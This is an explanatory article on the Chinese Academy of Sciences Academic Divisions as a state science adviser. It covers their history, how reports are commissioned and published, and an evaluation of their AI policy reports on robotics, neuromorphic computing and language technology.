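# Advisory reports on artificial intelligence from the Academic Divisions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences

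## How the Academic Divisions became a state adviser and how they commission reports

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is a large state institution made up of research institutes, a few universities, and a society of eminent scientists called the Academic Divisions (学部, *xuebu*, often shortened in English to CASAD). The society consists of all the academy's members, grouped by discipline, and the Chinese state treats it as its highest advisory body on science and technology. Its members write policy reports and shorter suggestions for the leadership of the Communist Party and for the State Council, China's cabinet. They have written on AIDS, energy, schooling and local development, and a growing number of their papers are about artificial intelligence.

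A member holds the title of academician (院士). The state confers it for life, and CASAD's *Members* page describes it as the highest academic honour in Chinese science and technology. Academicians keep their ordinary posts rather than becoming employees of the Divisions, and most of those posts are outside CAS. In 2015, according to China Daily, 298 of the 724 academicians worked in CAS institutes. The institutes had more than 68,000 staff at the time. Bai Chunli, then president of the academy, called the academicians' outside employment "a difficult issue" for anyone who wanted the Divisions to do more. A report from the Divisions is therefore not the work of a CAS laboratory, and its lead author may never have worked in one.

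### From governing research to advising on it

The Divisions began with real power over research. *On the Original Mission and Historical Contribution of the Academic Divisions* (Wang Yangzong, 2025) traces them to 1953, when the Party group that ran the academy wanted good scientists to help direct the fast-growing organisation. The academy asked 645 specialists for nominations and received 527 replies, which named 665 people. In April 1955 the Politburo reviewed the resulting list. Liu Shaoqi, who chaired the meeting, insisted that members have real scholarly standing and warned against giving Party officials seats because of their rank. The State Council approved 233 members on 31 May, and the Divisions opened the next day.

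Under provisional rules of June 1955, each division guided the annual and five-year plans of the institutes in its field and inspected their research. Until 1966 the divisions also handled senior promotions and the choice of supervisors for graduate students. Their first members formed the core of the group that drew up the national twelve-year plan for science in 1956. About 600 scientists worked on the plan, which listed 57 tasks.

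The Divisions were then inactive for more than ten years, a period that included the Cultural Revolution. The State Council let them resume work in 1979. An election added 283 members, bringing the total to 400. In 1981, a trial charter gave the Divisions more authority than they had ever had by making the assembly of all members the highest decision-making body of the whole academy. The assembly elected a 29-member presidium, which chose the academy's president.

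This arrangement lasted little more than two years. In December 1981 the State Council's leadership had already asked the academy to rethink its course so as to serve economic construction, and in 1983 two teams of investigators from the central government recommended changes to the way the academy ran itself. In January 1984 Vice-Premier Fang Yi announced the outcome to the members. Their assembly would now be the state's highest advisory body in science and technology, and membership would be an honorary title. (The word "academician" replaced "member of the Academic Divisions" only in 1993 and 1994.)

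Wang lists several losses from the change. Between 1981 and 1986, teams of members had visited and judged about sixty institutes, roughly half of those in the academy, but the work then lapsed for years. In 1987 the academy closed the Divisions' own offices and gave their duties to four bureaus at headquarters. It then had no academy-wide academic committee until 2013. Wang writes that under the structure in place by the end of the century, the Divisions no longer had a direct link to headquarters or to the institutes, which he calls both a constraint and a waste. The criticism deserves some weight because it appeared in an anniversary issue of the academy's own *Bulletin*, which the editors planned under the guidance of the office that serves the Divisions. Bai had complained of much the same gap in 2015, two years after the academy set up four new committees to close it.

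It is less clear that the advice suffered. The best-known proposals from the Divisions came from groups of members writing in their own names. In 1981, 89 members asked for a national fund for basic research, which grew into the National Natural Science Foundation of China. In March 1986, four members wrote to Deng Xiaoping about foreign high technology, and the State Council responded with the "863" research programme. Six members proposed an academy of engineering in 1992, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering opened two years later. Only the first of these proposals dates from the short period when the Divisions governed the academy.

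The Divisions began producing commissioned studies around the same time as the letters. The Division of Technological Sciences ran the first batch of consulting projects in the 1980s. In *Implementation and Influence of the First Batch of Consulting Projects of the Academic Divisions*, Fang, Li and Lü (2026) treat that batch as the point where the Divisions started to resemble a modern think tank. Working from archives, they judge that the projects had a positive effect on policy, though one of the three works for the Bureau of Academic Divisions, which organises such projects today.

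### From topic to finished report

The application form for a consulting project cites the Divisions' regulation on consulting work (中国科学院学部咨询评议工作规定), but the text does not appear to be public. By contrast, the Divisions' election website has seven sets of rules for choosing new members, under the heading *Measures and Rules*. Anyone who wants to know how a consulting project runs has to piece the procedure together from officials' remarks, staff accounts and the application form.

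One completed application form is available, the CAS Institute of High Energy Physics' *Strategic Study of Research Informatisation for Frontier and Interdisciplinary Fields* (2016). It proposes a one-year study of the networks, computing and data tools that scientists need. The form is good evidence of the route that an application was supposed to take, but its approval boxes are blank, so it does not show whether this one succeeded.

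According to CASAD's *Consultation and Evaluation* page, some projects are arranged by the Divisions themselves, some are suggested by members, and some are entrusted to the Divisions by others. Wang adds that the state seeks the opinion of the Divisions and of individual academicians when it prepares major decisions or drafts laws on science. No public document gives the share of projects from each origin, and for most reports it is unclear whether the government requested them. The main participants in the 2016 proposal had all taken part in an earlier consulting project on the same theme for the whole country, so the proposal seems to have grown out of that project.

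The applicant prepares two copies of the form, one for the standing committee of a division or the Consultation and Evaluation Committee and one for the organising institution. Judging by the three boxes at the end of the form, the division's standing committee gives its opinion first, then the Consultation and Evaluation Committee, and finally the Bureau of Academic Divisions decides on the funding. The applicant must describe the purpose, research content, earlier work, timetable and team, and say where the results will go. In this case, they were to go into a public report and a separate report to the State Council.

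An academician leads. Here it was the particle physicist Chen Hesheng, with two more academicians, eight specialists from different fields and three secretaries. The budget came to 500,000 yuan, all of it from the academy:

| Purpose | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Site visits (five trips, five people each) | 200,000 |
| Meetings (five, with fifteen people each) | 150,000 |
| Literature searches and experts' fees | 90,000 |
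| Publishing | 60,000 |

There is no line for salaried researchers, and the team members' affiliations on the form are all CAS institutes and centres. The Divisions may have formally lost their direct link to the institutes, as Wang argues, but this team depended completely on the institutes for its members. This is only one project, and a university physicist might have assembled a different group.

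The timetable allowed four months for visits and data collection, four for chapter drafts and two for joint revision. In *An Analysis on the Function of Science Think Tank of CASAD* (2006), Wang Shu and Liu Fengsong, who both worked in the office that served the academicians, describe how reports were written in practice. They say an academician usually ran everything from the choice of topic to the final revision, with too few research staff to help. The quality of a report therefore depended on how much time and energy that academician had, and the academician's own knowledge and interests influenced the result.

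Their main example is a pair of reports on AIDS from 2000 and 2004, led by the epidemiologist Zeng Yi. The team travelled to remote and high-risk areas and talked face to face with people at risk. It recommended condom promotion, needle exchange and methadone treatment, though some of this conflicted with the rules at the time. The team went ahead even though some people feared that a bleak account of the epidemic would harm China's image. Not all authors seem to have been as bold. At a forum on science advice during Lu Yongxiang's presidency of CAS, a vice-minister of science and technology said that authors had had to shape reports to policymakers' tastes or risk having them ignored, He Tao reported for the news site SciDev.Net.

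Less is known about the review of drafts than about any other step. The form has a page for the final accounts but no space for an assessment of the finished text. In 2006 Wang Shu and Liu wrote that the Divisions planned to improve the review of projects at both approval and completion, so some kind of closing review existed by then. In the best recent statement on the subject, Rao Zihe, the chair of the Consultation and Evaluation Committee, says that the standing committees of the individual divisions are responsible for checking reports. It remains unknown who reads a draft, whether outsiders take part and whether a reader can stop a report.

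Rao is a structural biologist at Tsinghua University and a member of the presidium. In *Rao Zihe: Cultivate Strategic Talent, Carry Forward the Scientific Spirit of "Seeking Truth"* (2025), an interview with the academy's *Bulletin*, he says the consulting system began with the first projects in 1986 and the presidium set up his committee in 1995. Successive committees have since written management rules. According to Rao, the presidium and his committee handle overall planning and coordination, while the standing committees choose topics, organise the work and check it. The academy's Institutes of Science and Development, a policy research body, provide support and bring the results together, which partly answers the 2006 complaint about missing staff. Rao wants topics to come from above as well as from below, with more effort on a few large ones. Because he was describing how the parts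 ought to work together, in an anniversary interview, his account is better evidence of how the work is divided than of how well the system functions.

The Bureau of Academic Divisions handles the Divisions' day-to-day work. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, its duties include drafting the Divisions' rules, serving the committees, and organising consulting projects and studies of scientific disciplines.

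### Consultative reports, academician suggestions and discipline strategy studies

A consultative report (咨询报告) is a policy paper produced by a consulting project, which has a team and a budget and involves at least two committees. An academician suggestion (院士建议) is a proposal from one or more academicians and does not require a project. The 1986 letter to Deng Xiaoping is the classic model for a suggestion. The published volumes label every item as one or the other, and the label matters because a suggestion may express the view of a single scientist. Wang's totals include both types.

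The *Bulletin* also runs articles under the joint heading "Divisions consultation and academician suggestions". One of them, *Developing Science Education Ecosystem in Line with Technological Innovation Trends* (Fan, Li and Wang, 2025), is by researchers from the Institutes of Science and Development and the academy's university. It is an ordinary journal paper, and such papers do not necessarily reproduce the text that leaders received.

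Discipline strategy studies (学科发展战略研究) assess where a field of science stands and where it should go. The Divisions run them jointly with the National Natural Science Foundation, the main funder of basic research. A different committee, the Academic and Publishing Committee chaired by the chemist Bao Xinhe, oversees them for the Divisions. In *Bao Xinhe: Strengthen Disciplinary Strategies, Achieve Academic Leadership* (2025), he describes a round that began in 2019 and took three years. More than 400 academicians and 3,000 other experts covered 18 disciplines and 19 frontier topics, and the results were published as a series of books. Scientists and funding officials can use these books directly, whereas consultative reports are written for political readers.

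A study usually takes about two years, according to Bao. Since 2022 the Divisions and the foundation have started 53 projects in a new round on emerging and cross-disciplinary fields. The round includes a fast track, which has produced first results on some topics within six months. Bao names artificial intelligence among the fields where the Divisions have organised strategic reports.

### The Chinese Academy of Engineering's published rules

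The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a separate institution, does similar advisory work and publishes its rules. Those rules do not bind CAS, but they indicate, by comparison, how much of the CAS procedure is not public.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering's general rules, the *Regulations on Academicians' Science and Technology Consulting* (2025), provide for funding from the central budget and give the academy the copyright in the results, except in special cases. The academy's *Measures for Science and Technology Strategy Consulting Projects* (2025) cover projects from the first idea to archiving. Topics may come from the Party leadership and the State Council, the academy's Party group, its consulting committee, government departments or academicians. A "major" project needs at least ten academicians from three divisions and runs for one to two years, while a "key" project needs five academicians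 and should finish within one year.

The applicant is normally an academician, but in new or empty fields another senior expert may apply. Every academician below senior status also has a duty to head at least one project or sub-project in four years. Reviewers examine the substance and the budget separately, the consulting committee considers their findings, and the academy's Party group decides. The 2016 CAS form has no box for a Party group, but the CAS Party group may still take part in such decisions.

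At the end of a project, the team at the engineering academy submits a full report and a short version of about 3,000 characters, and goes through another double review. Three failures on either substance or finances end the project and bar its leader from applying again for two years. A major project must normally produce at least one paper for the Party leadership and the State Council, while papers from a key project can be addressed to a ministry or a provincial government. Under the rules, teams should also actively seek a written instruction (批示), which is a note that a leader makes on a document, or the adoption of their findings in policy.

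## How the reports reach central leaders and what the public sees

The academy can formally submit a report to central leaders, who can then write instructions on it. Academicians can also write to leaders in their own names, and government bodies can ask for advice.

The Divisions normally submit consultative reports formally, as they did when they sent their AIDS reports of 2000 and 2004 to the State Council. Wang Yangzong writes that leaders of the Party centre (the Party's top leadership), the State Council and the ministries concerned have paid attention to reports from the past decade. It is much less clear what happens to a report inside the State Council, because the published histories do not name the office that receives it or the people who decide which leader should read it.

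A letter does not have to go through any of the project procedure. A ministry that requests a study will probably read it, but the ministry also chooses the question that the study addresses.

Some academicians hardly need a formal channel to central leaders because they sit on the Party's Central Committee. *Fueling China's Innovation*, a 2024 study by McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted 20 CAS academicians among the current committee's 205 members, compared with eight in the committee that sat from 2012 to 2017. These members may be able to raise a proposal in person, which would leave no public trace.

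Advice of this kind is part of a wider Chinese practice called internal reference (内参, *neican*), in which advisers write papers only for officials. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, which presents work by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, describes such papers as reaching decision-makers directly instead of passing through each level of the bureaucracy. Advisory bodies, universities, think tanks and news organisations all write them, so the Divisions compete with many others for leaders' time.

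### What a written instruction proves

According to China Media Project's *written comment*, a leader's written instruction on a policy paper shows the leader's approval and gives the paper a better chance of advancing through the system. Some Chinese universities and think tanks value an instruction from a leader at provincial level or above as highly as an article in a core journal. Advisers therefore have a reason to seek instructions even if no policy follows.

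An instruction is good evidence that a senior person saw the paper, or at least a summary of it. It is weaker evidence that the paper affected policy, because a leader may only ask a ministry to look into the matter. A list of academicians' advisory reports on Chongqing University's website records instructions and adoption separately. These are local reports, mostly for the Chongqing government, and not the work of the Divisions. Of the first ten entries, six have an instruction from city leaders, two are marked "adopted", and two have neither. The adopted papers, a study of where to put a railway station and an industrial plan for a development zone, both had an obvious user. The six with instructions give broader policy advice, on subjects like land transfers and smart manufacturing.

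CAS does not appear to publish a similar list for the Divisions, or any count of the instructions their reports have received. It may not always have kept good records. In 2006, Wang Shu and Liu wrote that the Divisions were still planning a system to track the effects of their reports.

### Three successful letters and one that stalled

The best-documented successes are the three proposals of 1981, 1986 and 1992. Wang Yangzong gives the signatories, the addressees and the decisions that followed.

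At the 1981 members' assembly, Zhang Wenyu, Cao Tianqin and 87 others asked the Party centre and the State Council to set aside money for basic research across the country. The academy got its own science fund the next year, and on that basis the State Council approved the National Natural Science Foundation in February 1986, almost five years after the request. By 2014 the foundation was granting about 20 billion yuan a year to nearly 60,000 projects, according to China Daily.

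The letter about high technology got results much faster. Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun sent it to Deng Xiaoping on 3 March 1986, and the "863" programme takes its name from that year and month. They proposed that China track and study the strategic technologies that other countries were developing. Wang Yangzong writes that Deng took the letter very seriously and that the State Council acted on it.

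The idea for an engineering academy took more than ten years to succeed. Members of the Division of Technological Sciences had proposed one several times since the Divisions resumed work in 1979. In April 1992, Zhang Guangdou, Wang Daheng, Shi Changxu and three others wrote to the Party centre and the State Council. Jiang Zemin, then the Party's general secretary, noticed the proposal, and preparations began at once. The State Council decided to create the academy in October 1993, the Politburo Standing Committee approved the decision in January 1994, and the academy opened that June.

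These cases are stronger than most claims of influence because each letter asked for a specific thing that did not exist, and a dated decision to create it followed. But the engineers' earlier failures suggest that the 1992 letter succeeded partly because the leadership had become more receptive.

Wang's history also describes a letter whose request stalled, although he does not present it as a test of influence. In January 1985, the five executive chairs of the academy's presidium, including the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, asked the Party centre to make all members of the Divisions academicians. They were well placed to ask, and the Party's Central Secretariat had decided on a change of title only a month earlier. But scientists and officials disagreed over whether every member should receive the new title, and the question stayed open until 1993. Elections of new members stopped for years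 in the meantime.

Other letters must have led nowhere, and historians have had less reason to write about them. The successes have become part of the institution's reputation. McFaul and colleagues credit "CAS recommendations" with the 863 programme, and the chair of the Divisions' consultation committee, in a 2026 preface, cites all three proposals as achievements of the academy's advisory work. But the success of these letters is poor evidence that commissioned reports have the same effect.

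### Matching the AIDS reports to later policy

For commissioned reports, the most detailed attempt to trace influence is still the 2006 study by Wang Shu and Liu. They set the advice on AIDS beside the measures that the government took later. The clearest matches come from the report of February 2000:

| Advice in 2000 | Later measure |
|---|---|
| A leading group under the premier or a vice-premier | State Council committee under Vice-Premier Wu Yi, February 2004 |
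| More money | Central AIDS funding up from 15 million to 100 million yuan a year, from 2001 |
| Trials of methadone treatment | Health ministry's trial scheme, February 2003 |
| Condom education for people at high risk | Official guidance on promoting condoms, July 2004 |
| Tighter legal control of the blood supply | Health ministry's rules for blood stations, November 2005 |

Wang Shu and Liu find that the main lines of policy agreed with the reports and that some details were identical. They conclude that the reports had an important influence, but concede that, for "institutional reasons", they cannot tell how far the state adopted the advice.

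That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Matching can show that the advice came first and that the policy resembled it, but both could have come from the same source. The team drew on the experience of other countries, which health officials could study for themselves. Officials also worked closely with the scientists on the research, so some ideas in the reports may have come from the ministries. The second report urged the government to carry out its own five-year action plan. It came out in March 2004, a month after Wu Yi's committee, so it cannot have prompted that decision.

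Any group of experts would have asked for more money and better leadership, so the matches on those points are weak evidence that the report influenced policy. The match on methadone, clean needles and condoms is stronger evidence because that advice went against some rules of the time. The government's plan for 2006 to 2010 included methadone clinics in every county or city with at least 500 registered drug users. Showing that the report caused any of this would still require something like a leader's note or a ministry file that refers to it.

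### The argument over publication

Outsiders could check such claims more easily if they could read the reports when leaders did. Lu Yongxiang called for the academy to make all its consultative reports public unless they involved state secrets. He was speaking at the same forum on science advice where Zhang Laiwu, the vice-minister, spoke of authors shaping reports to policymakers' tastes. The forum took place on 15 April, probably around 2009, but He Tao's article about it a month later does not give the year.

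Lu favored disclosure because he expected it to create public pressure that would encourage policymakers to accept the advice. Zhu Daoben, who was in charge of the academy's consulting work, thought openness would make the reports more credible and attract more researchers. Cao Xiaoye, the academy's vice secretary-general, said the authors should have the courage to comment on the government's actions.

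Advisers may be franker in private, and leaders may take criticism better when nobody else can read it. But the reports Zhang described were already confidential, and evidently not all their authors were frank. Publication might make authors franker, or it might give them a second audience to worry about. In his 2025 interview, Rao Zihe says that the Divisions' advisers have always told the truth and relied on evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the remark by Zhang, who as a vice-minister was one of the officials such advice was meant for.

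From 2000 to the time of the forum, the Divisions submitted 120 consultative reports to the central government, or about 13 a year if the forum was in 2009. Wang Yangzong gives a figure of nearly 400 for the decade or so to April 2025, or about 40 a year, but this includes academician suggestions as well as reports, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### The book series

Readers outside government mostly see these papers in a series of books. The series began in 2009 as *Records of Chinese Scientists' Thinking* (中国科学家思想录), which ran to 16 volumes, and the academy renamed it *Consultative Advice of CAS Academicians* (中国科学院院士咨询建议) in 2026. The preface to the renamed series, signed by the chair of the consultation committee in June 2026, describes the books as yearly collections of the Divisions' reports and suggestions. It says they are meant to help governments, industry and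 scientists, and to let the public see how scientific decisions are made, but it does not mention Lu's idea of putting pressure on policymakers.

Volume 20 has texts from 2021 and volume 22 has texts from 2023, so readers had to wait roughly three to five years. Volumes 19 and 23 carry the same preface. If the numbering follows the years, the 16 older volumes stop at about 2017 and the academy is now clearing a long backlog. Some seasonal forecasts were published years after the seasons they covered. Volume 20 includes a forecast of temperatures in northern China for the winter of 2020 to 2021, and volume 22 has one for spring 2023 in the north-east, with advice for farmers.

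The editors do not explain how they choose texts. Volume 20 has 29 texts and volume 22 has 26. Average output is about 40 a year, so the volumes would omit roughly a third, though output in those two years may have been lower. The two volumes do cover some awkward subjects: cybersecurity, semiconductor materials, the flood risk to Xiong'an (the new city that the government is building near Beijing) and, in a few texts, artificial intelligence. The most sensitive papers on these subjects may be among those missing.

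Most of the texts are only four to six pages long, and the public sees them several years after the recommendations were made. A note at the end of each gives the year and the type of paper, but not whether leaders received the same wording. There is also no information about who asked for the paper, when it went to the leadership or what reply it got, and very little about what happened afterwards.

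The academy now publicizes its advisory work more. On 9 July 2026 it held a press conference on its first major batch of think-tank output since becoming the official "National S&T Think Tank" in 2025, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Releases Think Tank Outputs in Beijing* (2026).

### Advice from an interested party

Late publication also makes it harder to judge whether the advice serves the people who give it. McFaul and colleagues point out that CAS helps to shape science policy while running laboratories and backing companies that depend on that policy. They suggest that it may therefore oppose changes that would weaken its position, even if those changes would be good for Chinese science, but they give no example. CAS has a large stake in that policy. By their figures, it accounted for 28 per cent of China's spending on basic research in 2023, and between 2010 and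 2021 its institutes published more than twice as many papers related to AI as the next Chinese institution.

One reply to the suggestion of self-interest is that most academicians work outside CAS, and a university chemist has no obvious reason to protect the academy's budget. The proposal for an engineering academy is also hard to explain as simple self-interest, because its six signatories were asking the state to create a second national academy alongside their own.

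This answers only part of the objection. Academicians outside CAS still have laboratories and disciplines that gain from more funding, and scientists were asking for research money when they campaigned for the science fund. In one of the 2023 suggestions in volume 22, Guo Huadong and others ask the state to back an international research programme that Chinese scientists had started in 2016. Another text in the same volume contains advice on research funding and the governance of large scientific facilities. CAS ran 80 per cent of those facilities in 2016, according to McFaul and colleagues.

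## Reports on AI industry, language technology and governance, 2015 to 2023

In February 2019 the Chinese Academy of Sciences posted *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* in English. A task force led by Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, had done the underlying study with support from the Academic Divisions. Much of the text is about robots.

That emphasis fits Zhang's career. According to his Tsinghua University biography, he researched AI at the University of Illinois from 1980 to 1982, served on the robotics expert group of the 863 programme, and became an academician in 1995.

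### Zhang Bo's diagnosis and recommendations

Zhang's team reported that four foreign companies held most of the industrial robot market: Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, KUKA of Germany and ABB of Switzerland. Chinese manufacturers depended on foreign suppliers for the parts that make a robot arm precise, such as servo motors, controllers and reducers (gears that slow a motor down so that a joint moves accurately). The team estimated that Chinese-made arms were at least five to ten years behind in value for money and in how long they ran between faults.

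Service robots, which work in places like homes and hospitals, were a younger business, with more than 400 companies worldwide. Professors or other specialists had founded most of the leading firms, which owned their core technology. Chinese newcomers such as Ecovacs and UBTECH had few key technologies and a small share of the market.

The team was much more hopeful about AI itself. Chinese research had started in 1978, two decades after American research, but the field had moved slowly in those years. The team therefore thought China was "basically at the same starting point as other countries". Demand was also strong. China's industrial robotics was growing by 35 per cent a year, against 9 per cent in Germany and 6 per cent in Japan.

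The argument for an equal start is weak. Slow progress in earlier decades does not show who was ahead once deep learning took off around 2012, and the team compares neither researchers nor results across countries. A country with few robots can also add them quickly by buying foreign ones. And a smart robot needs the same gears and motors as an ordinary one, so Chinese firms would still have depended on their suppliers even if their software had been equal.

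The recommendations come in five groups:

1. Coordinate research from the top. The team thought that China cared about applications but neglected the hardware, software and interfaces that all AI systems share.
2. Pick demonstration projects that matter for national security or key industries, and use the state's ability to pool resources. The examples range from assembly lines for fighter aircraft and warships to smart homes for the elderly.
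3. Strengthen the industrial base with policies that favour specialised local makers of motors, reducers, controllers and sensors.
4. Set up national laboratories or innovation centres for AI and intelligent machines, or make better use of existing ones, and agree on standards for parts and data.
5. Train people who can work across disciplines, in new institutes at leading universities and at CAS.

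The English text gives no costs or deadlines for any of this and does not assign the work to particular ministries. The requested laboratories and institutes would also have benefited scientists like those who asked for them.

### The bet on brain-inspired computing

Zhang's team wanted to organise the whole effort around neuromorphic computing, which uses chips whose circuits imitate neurons and their connections. IBM had shown such a chip, TrueNorth, in 2014. It had a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections, and ran on 63 milliwatts, a tiny fraction of the power an ordinary computer uses.

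The team argued that neuromorphic machines suit AI problems better than traditional computers. If China mastered them early, it could supply the basic hardware and software for AI, grow its own equivalents of Intel, IBM and Microsoft, and avoid a repeat of robotics, where others controlled the key parts. This strategy for catching up was sensible, since a latecomer has a better chance in a technology that nobody dominates yet, but it depended on neuromorphic machines becoming the normal way to run AI.

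Zhang Xu and Ruan Meihua (2024), in *Development of Brain-Inspired Intelligence Industry in Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area*, describe the industry as still at an early stage in one of the regions that had invested in it. The region had the beginnings of an industrial chain, but some links were weak, the industry lacked a supply chain, and its products needed more uses. Wu Jiaqing and Ren Dapeng (2025), in *Development of Artificial Intelligence Chips in China*, treat neuromorphic chips as one of three types, alongside chips for data centres and local devices. They find that Chinese AI chips in general still fall short in performance and in their supply chain.

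The team was right to worry about dependence on foreign hardware, but it chose the wrong remedy, or at least chose it too early. In its history of AI, it credited graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, with helping to drive the recent progress, yet it recommended nothing on them. Deng Zhidong, a colleague of Zhang's at Tsinghua, did better on this point. In *Suggestions on Developing China's AI Technology and Industry* (2016), he also backed brain-inspired chips, but he asked for Chinese GPU cards similar to Nvidia's and public centres to collect training data as well.

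None of the five groups of recommendations covers safety, ethics, privacy or legal liability. The team expected new machines to take over up to 60 per cent of human work in some uses, compared with about 5 per cent in earlier industrial revolutions. It counted this as an opportunity and proposed no measures for the workers.

### The report and the State Council's AI plan of 2017

The date of the original study matters because the State Council issued a national AI plan in July 2017, which the study could have influenced if Zhang's team finished first. The English page gives only the date of posting, 28 February 2019, which is much later than the research. The latest dated event on the page is a Japanese robot programme of 2015. The page draws heavily on "Made in China 2025", the industrial policy of that period, but mentions neither the State Council's plan nor AlphaGo, the Google program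 that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and made AI a popular subject in China.

Deng's article is another clue to the date of the Chinese text. It came out soon after the AlphaGo match, and some of its passages are almost the same as passages in the report. Both texts describe AI's "fundamental" and "key" role in nearly identical terms, and both say that China is not far behind in research and has advantages in its market and in government support. Deng worked in the Tsinghua laboratory that Zhang had once headed. He does not mention the task force, so it is unclear who borrowed from whom, but the Chinese text probably dates from 2015 or early 2016.

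The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is dated 8 July, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives 20 July as the date of issue. Several of the plan's measures resemble the advice from Zhang's team, but there are also notable differences.

| Subject | Zhang's team | State Council, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| China's position in AI | Roughly level with other countries | Leading in speech and image recognition, well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips |
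| Brain-inspired computing | The centre of the whole effort | One of eight areas of basic theory, plus work on chips |
| Robots | Local production of key parts | Work on core parts and sensors, plus safety standards |
| Training | Interdisciplinary institutes at top universities and CAS | AI degrees, AI colleges and more postgraduate places |
| Targets | None | World-leading by 2030, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan |
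| Safety and ethics | None | Rules on liability, codes of conduct for designers, safety testing and supervision of algorithms |

The similarities are weak evidence of influence because many people wanted the same things. Industrial policy already covered robot parts. The State Council notes that the government had a three-year AI programme before the 2017 plan, and Deng reports that the heads of Baidu and the speech-technology company iFlytek called for a national AI strategy at the annual political meetings in March 2016. The State Council did not adopt the most distinctive idea from Zhang's team, which was to centre AI policy on neuromorphic computing. Instead, it put algorithms at the core of its technology programme, with data and hardware as the foundation.

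The plan's safety measures must have had other origins. They include research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, and supervision of algorithms from design to use. The State Council also wanted officials to monitor AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the longer term, and it promised retraining for people who lost work to AI.

In their summary of CAS's influence on policy, McFaul and colleagues name the science fund and the 863 and 973 research programmes, but not the AI plan. Zhang's report may still have helped make the case for a plan, perhaps through people who worked on both. Showing this would require at least the report's submission date.

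Scientists could also brief politicians in person. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a translation of a lecture Tan gave to the standing committee of China's legislature on AI's development and social impact. It appeared three months before the English version of Zhang's report, which describes AI's social impact almost entirely as better services and higher productivity.

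### Li Qihu's report on language technology

By 2021 the Divisions were treating AI as a security issue as well as an industrial one. *Raise the Level of Language Intelligence Technology and Promote China's AI*, a 2021 consultative report by Li Qihu and others, covers speech recognition, machine translation and software that analyses text. The academy published it in 2026 in the twentieth volume of its book series.

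Li's team bases its security case mostly on American actions. In 2012, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a project to help intelligence analysts find hidden information in large numbers of documents. In 2015, it listed speech recognition and translation among its breakthrough technologies for national security. Some advanced combat aircraft already had voice controls. According to the team, a 2018 US export-control law limited several language technologies. In October 2019, the United States added Chinese language-technology companies to a trade blacklist. The team thought these restrictions were obviously intended to hold China back.

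It then lists the field's technical weaknesses. Developers did not combine learning from data with expert knowledge. Their models were hard to interpret, learned poorly from interaction and made little use of structured knowledge. Good language data was scarce, and systems performed poorly on non-standard speech and languages with few written records.

The team makes six recommendations. The main one is to combine "empirical" methods, which learn patterns from data, with "rational" methods, in which specialists analyse language and write down what they find. Following from this, the team recommends developing knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them, and finding ways to move knowledge between these databases and neural networks. It also wants more shared language resources, partly through crowdsourcing.

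The other four recommendations are about use and support. The state should pay for translation between Chinese and the languages of Belt and Road countries where the market would not pay for it, and should use the technology for intelligence analysis in many languages. It should also back large applications in schools and courts. Researchers should borrow across disciplines, for example by using voice analysis to help diagnose Parkinson's disease. Linguists should study how Chinese characters link form, sound and meaning, which the team hoped would lead to machines analyzing meaning more deeply.

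Large language models came instead from training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, with far less expert analysis of language than Li's team wanted. OpenAI had released an early example, GPT-3, in 2020, but the report mentions neither that model nor the method. It also leaves computing power out of its list of weaknesses, although the method needs a great deal of it. Chinese developers succeeded with the method anyway. In early 2025, *Suggestions on Building China's Artificial Intelligence Open Source Innovation Ecosystem*, by Long Yuntao and colleagues, cited the release and wide use of open models such as DeepSeek.

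The report has aged better on interpretability. In February 2026 Liu Ruochuan, a mathematician at Peking University, still described interpretability, reliable reasoning and safety as fundamental problems for mainstream models in his application to set up a mathematics and AI committee in the Chinese Mathematical Society. He also pointed to the success of combining large models with symbolic methods in proving theorems. That is closer to what Li's team had in mind, but the purpose is different. Formal rules let a computer check a proof, whereas Li's team wanted expert knowledge to improve the model's understanding of language.

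The main recommendation was also not new to the government. The State Council's 2017 plan had already called for methods that combine learning from data with guidance from knowledge, and for more interpretable AI, learning from small samples, deep semantic analysis and smart courts. If later policy resembles Li's advice on these points, the simplest explanation is that both follow the 2017 plan.

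Li's team wanted AI to help judges reach suitable verdicts and to reduce differences between sentences in similar cases, although it had just identified poor interpretability as a weakness of the technology. A defendant has an interest in knowing why a machine suggested a sentence, but the team proposed no right to an explanation and no limit on how far judges may rely on the system.

### What the titles on ethics and governance show

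The contents lists of the 2021 and 2023 volumes include six texts on ethics, data security or the governance of new technology. Neither list includes authors' names.

| Year | Title in English | Chinese title |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Suggestions on the challenges of governing a social system that merges humans and machines | 关于应对人机融合社会系统治理挑战的建议 |
| 2021 | Strengthen education in scientific morality and ethics, and build up the governance system | 加强我国科学道德与伦理教育，推进治理体系建设 |
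| 2023 | ChatGPT's challenges to the governance of science and education in China, and suggested responses | ChatGPT对我国科教治理的挑战及对策建议 |
| 2023 | Assessment of security risks to China's scientific and technological data, with suggestions | 关于我国科技数据安全风险的研判及建议 |
| 2023 | Suggestions on strengthening the ethical regulation of brain science in China | 关于加强我国脑科学领域伦理规制的建议 |
| 2023 | Ethical risks that frontier research and technology may cause, and suggested responses | 当前前沿科学研究、技术开发可能引发的伦理风险及应对建议 |

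The titles show that academicians were writing about the governance of technology by 2021 and that at least one group responded to ChatGPT within about a year of its release in November 2022, but not what anyone recommended. A paper on ChatGPT and education, for example, could propose banning it from coursework or introducing it in every classroom.

Only the ChatGPT title names an AI system, and it covers ChatGPT's effect on science and education, the academicians' own institutions. The text on merging humans and machines probably deals with AI too. It is less clear whether the others do, because "frontier research" could equally mean gene editing, and the security of scientific data was a problem long before AI made such data more valuable.

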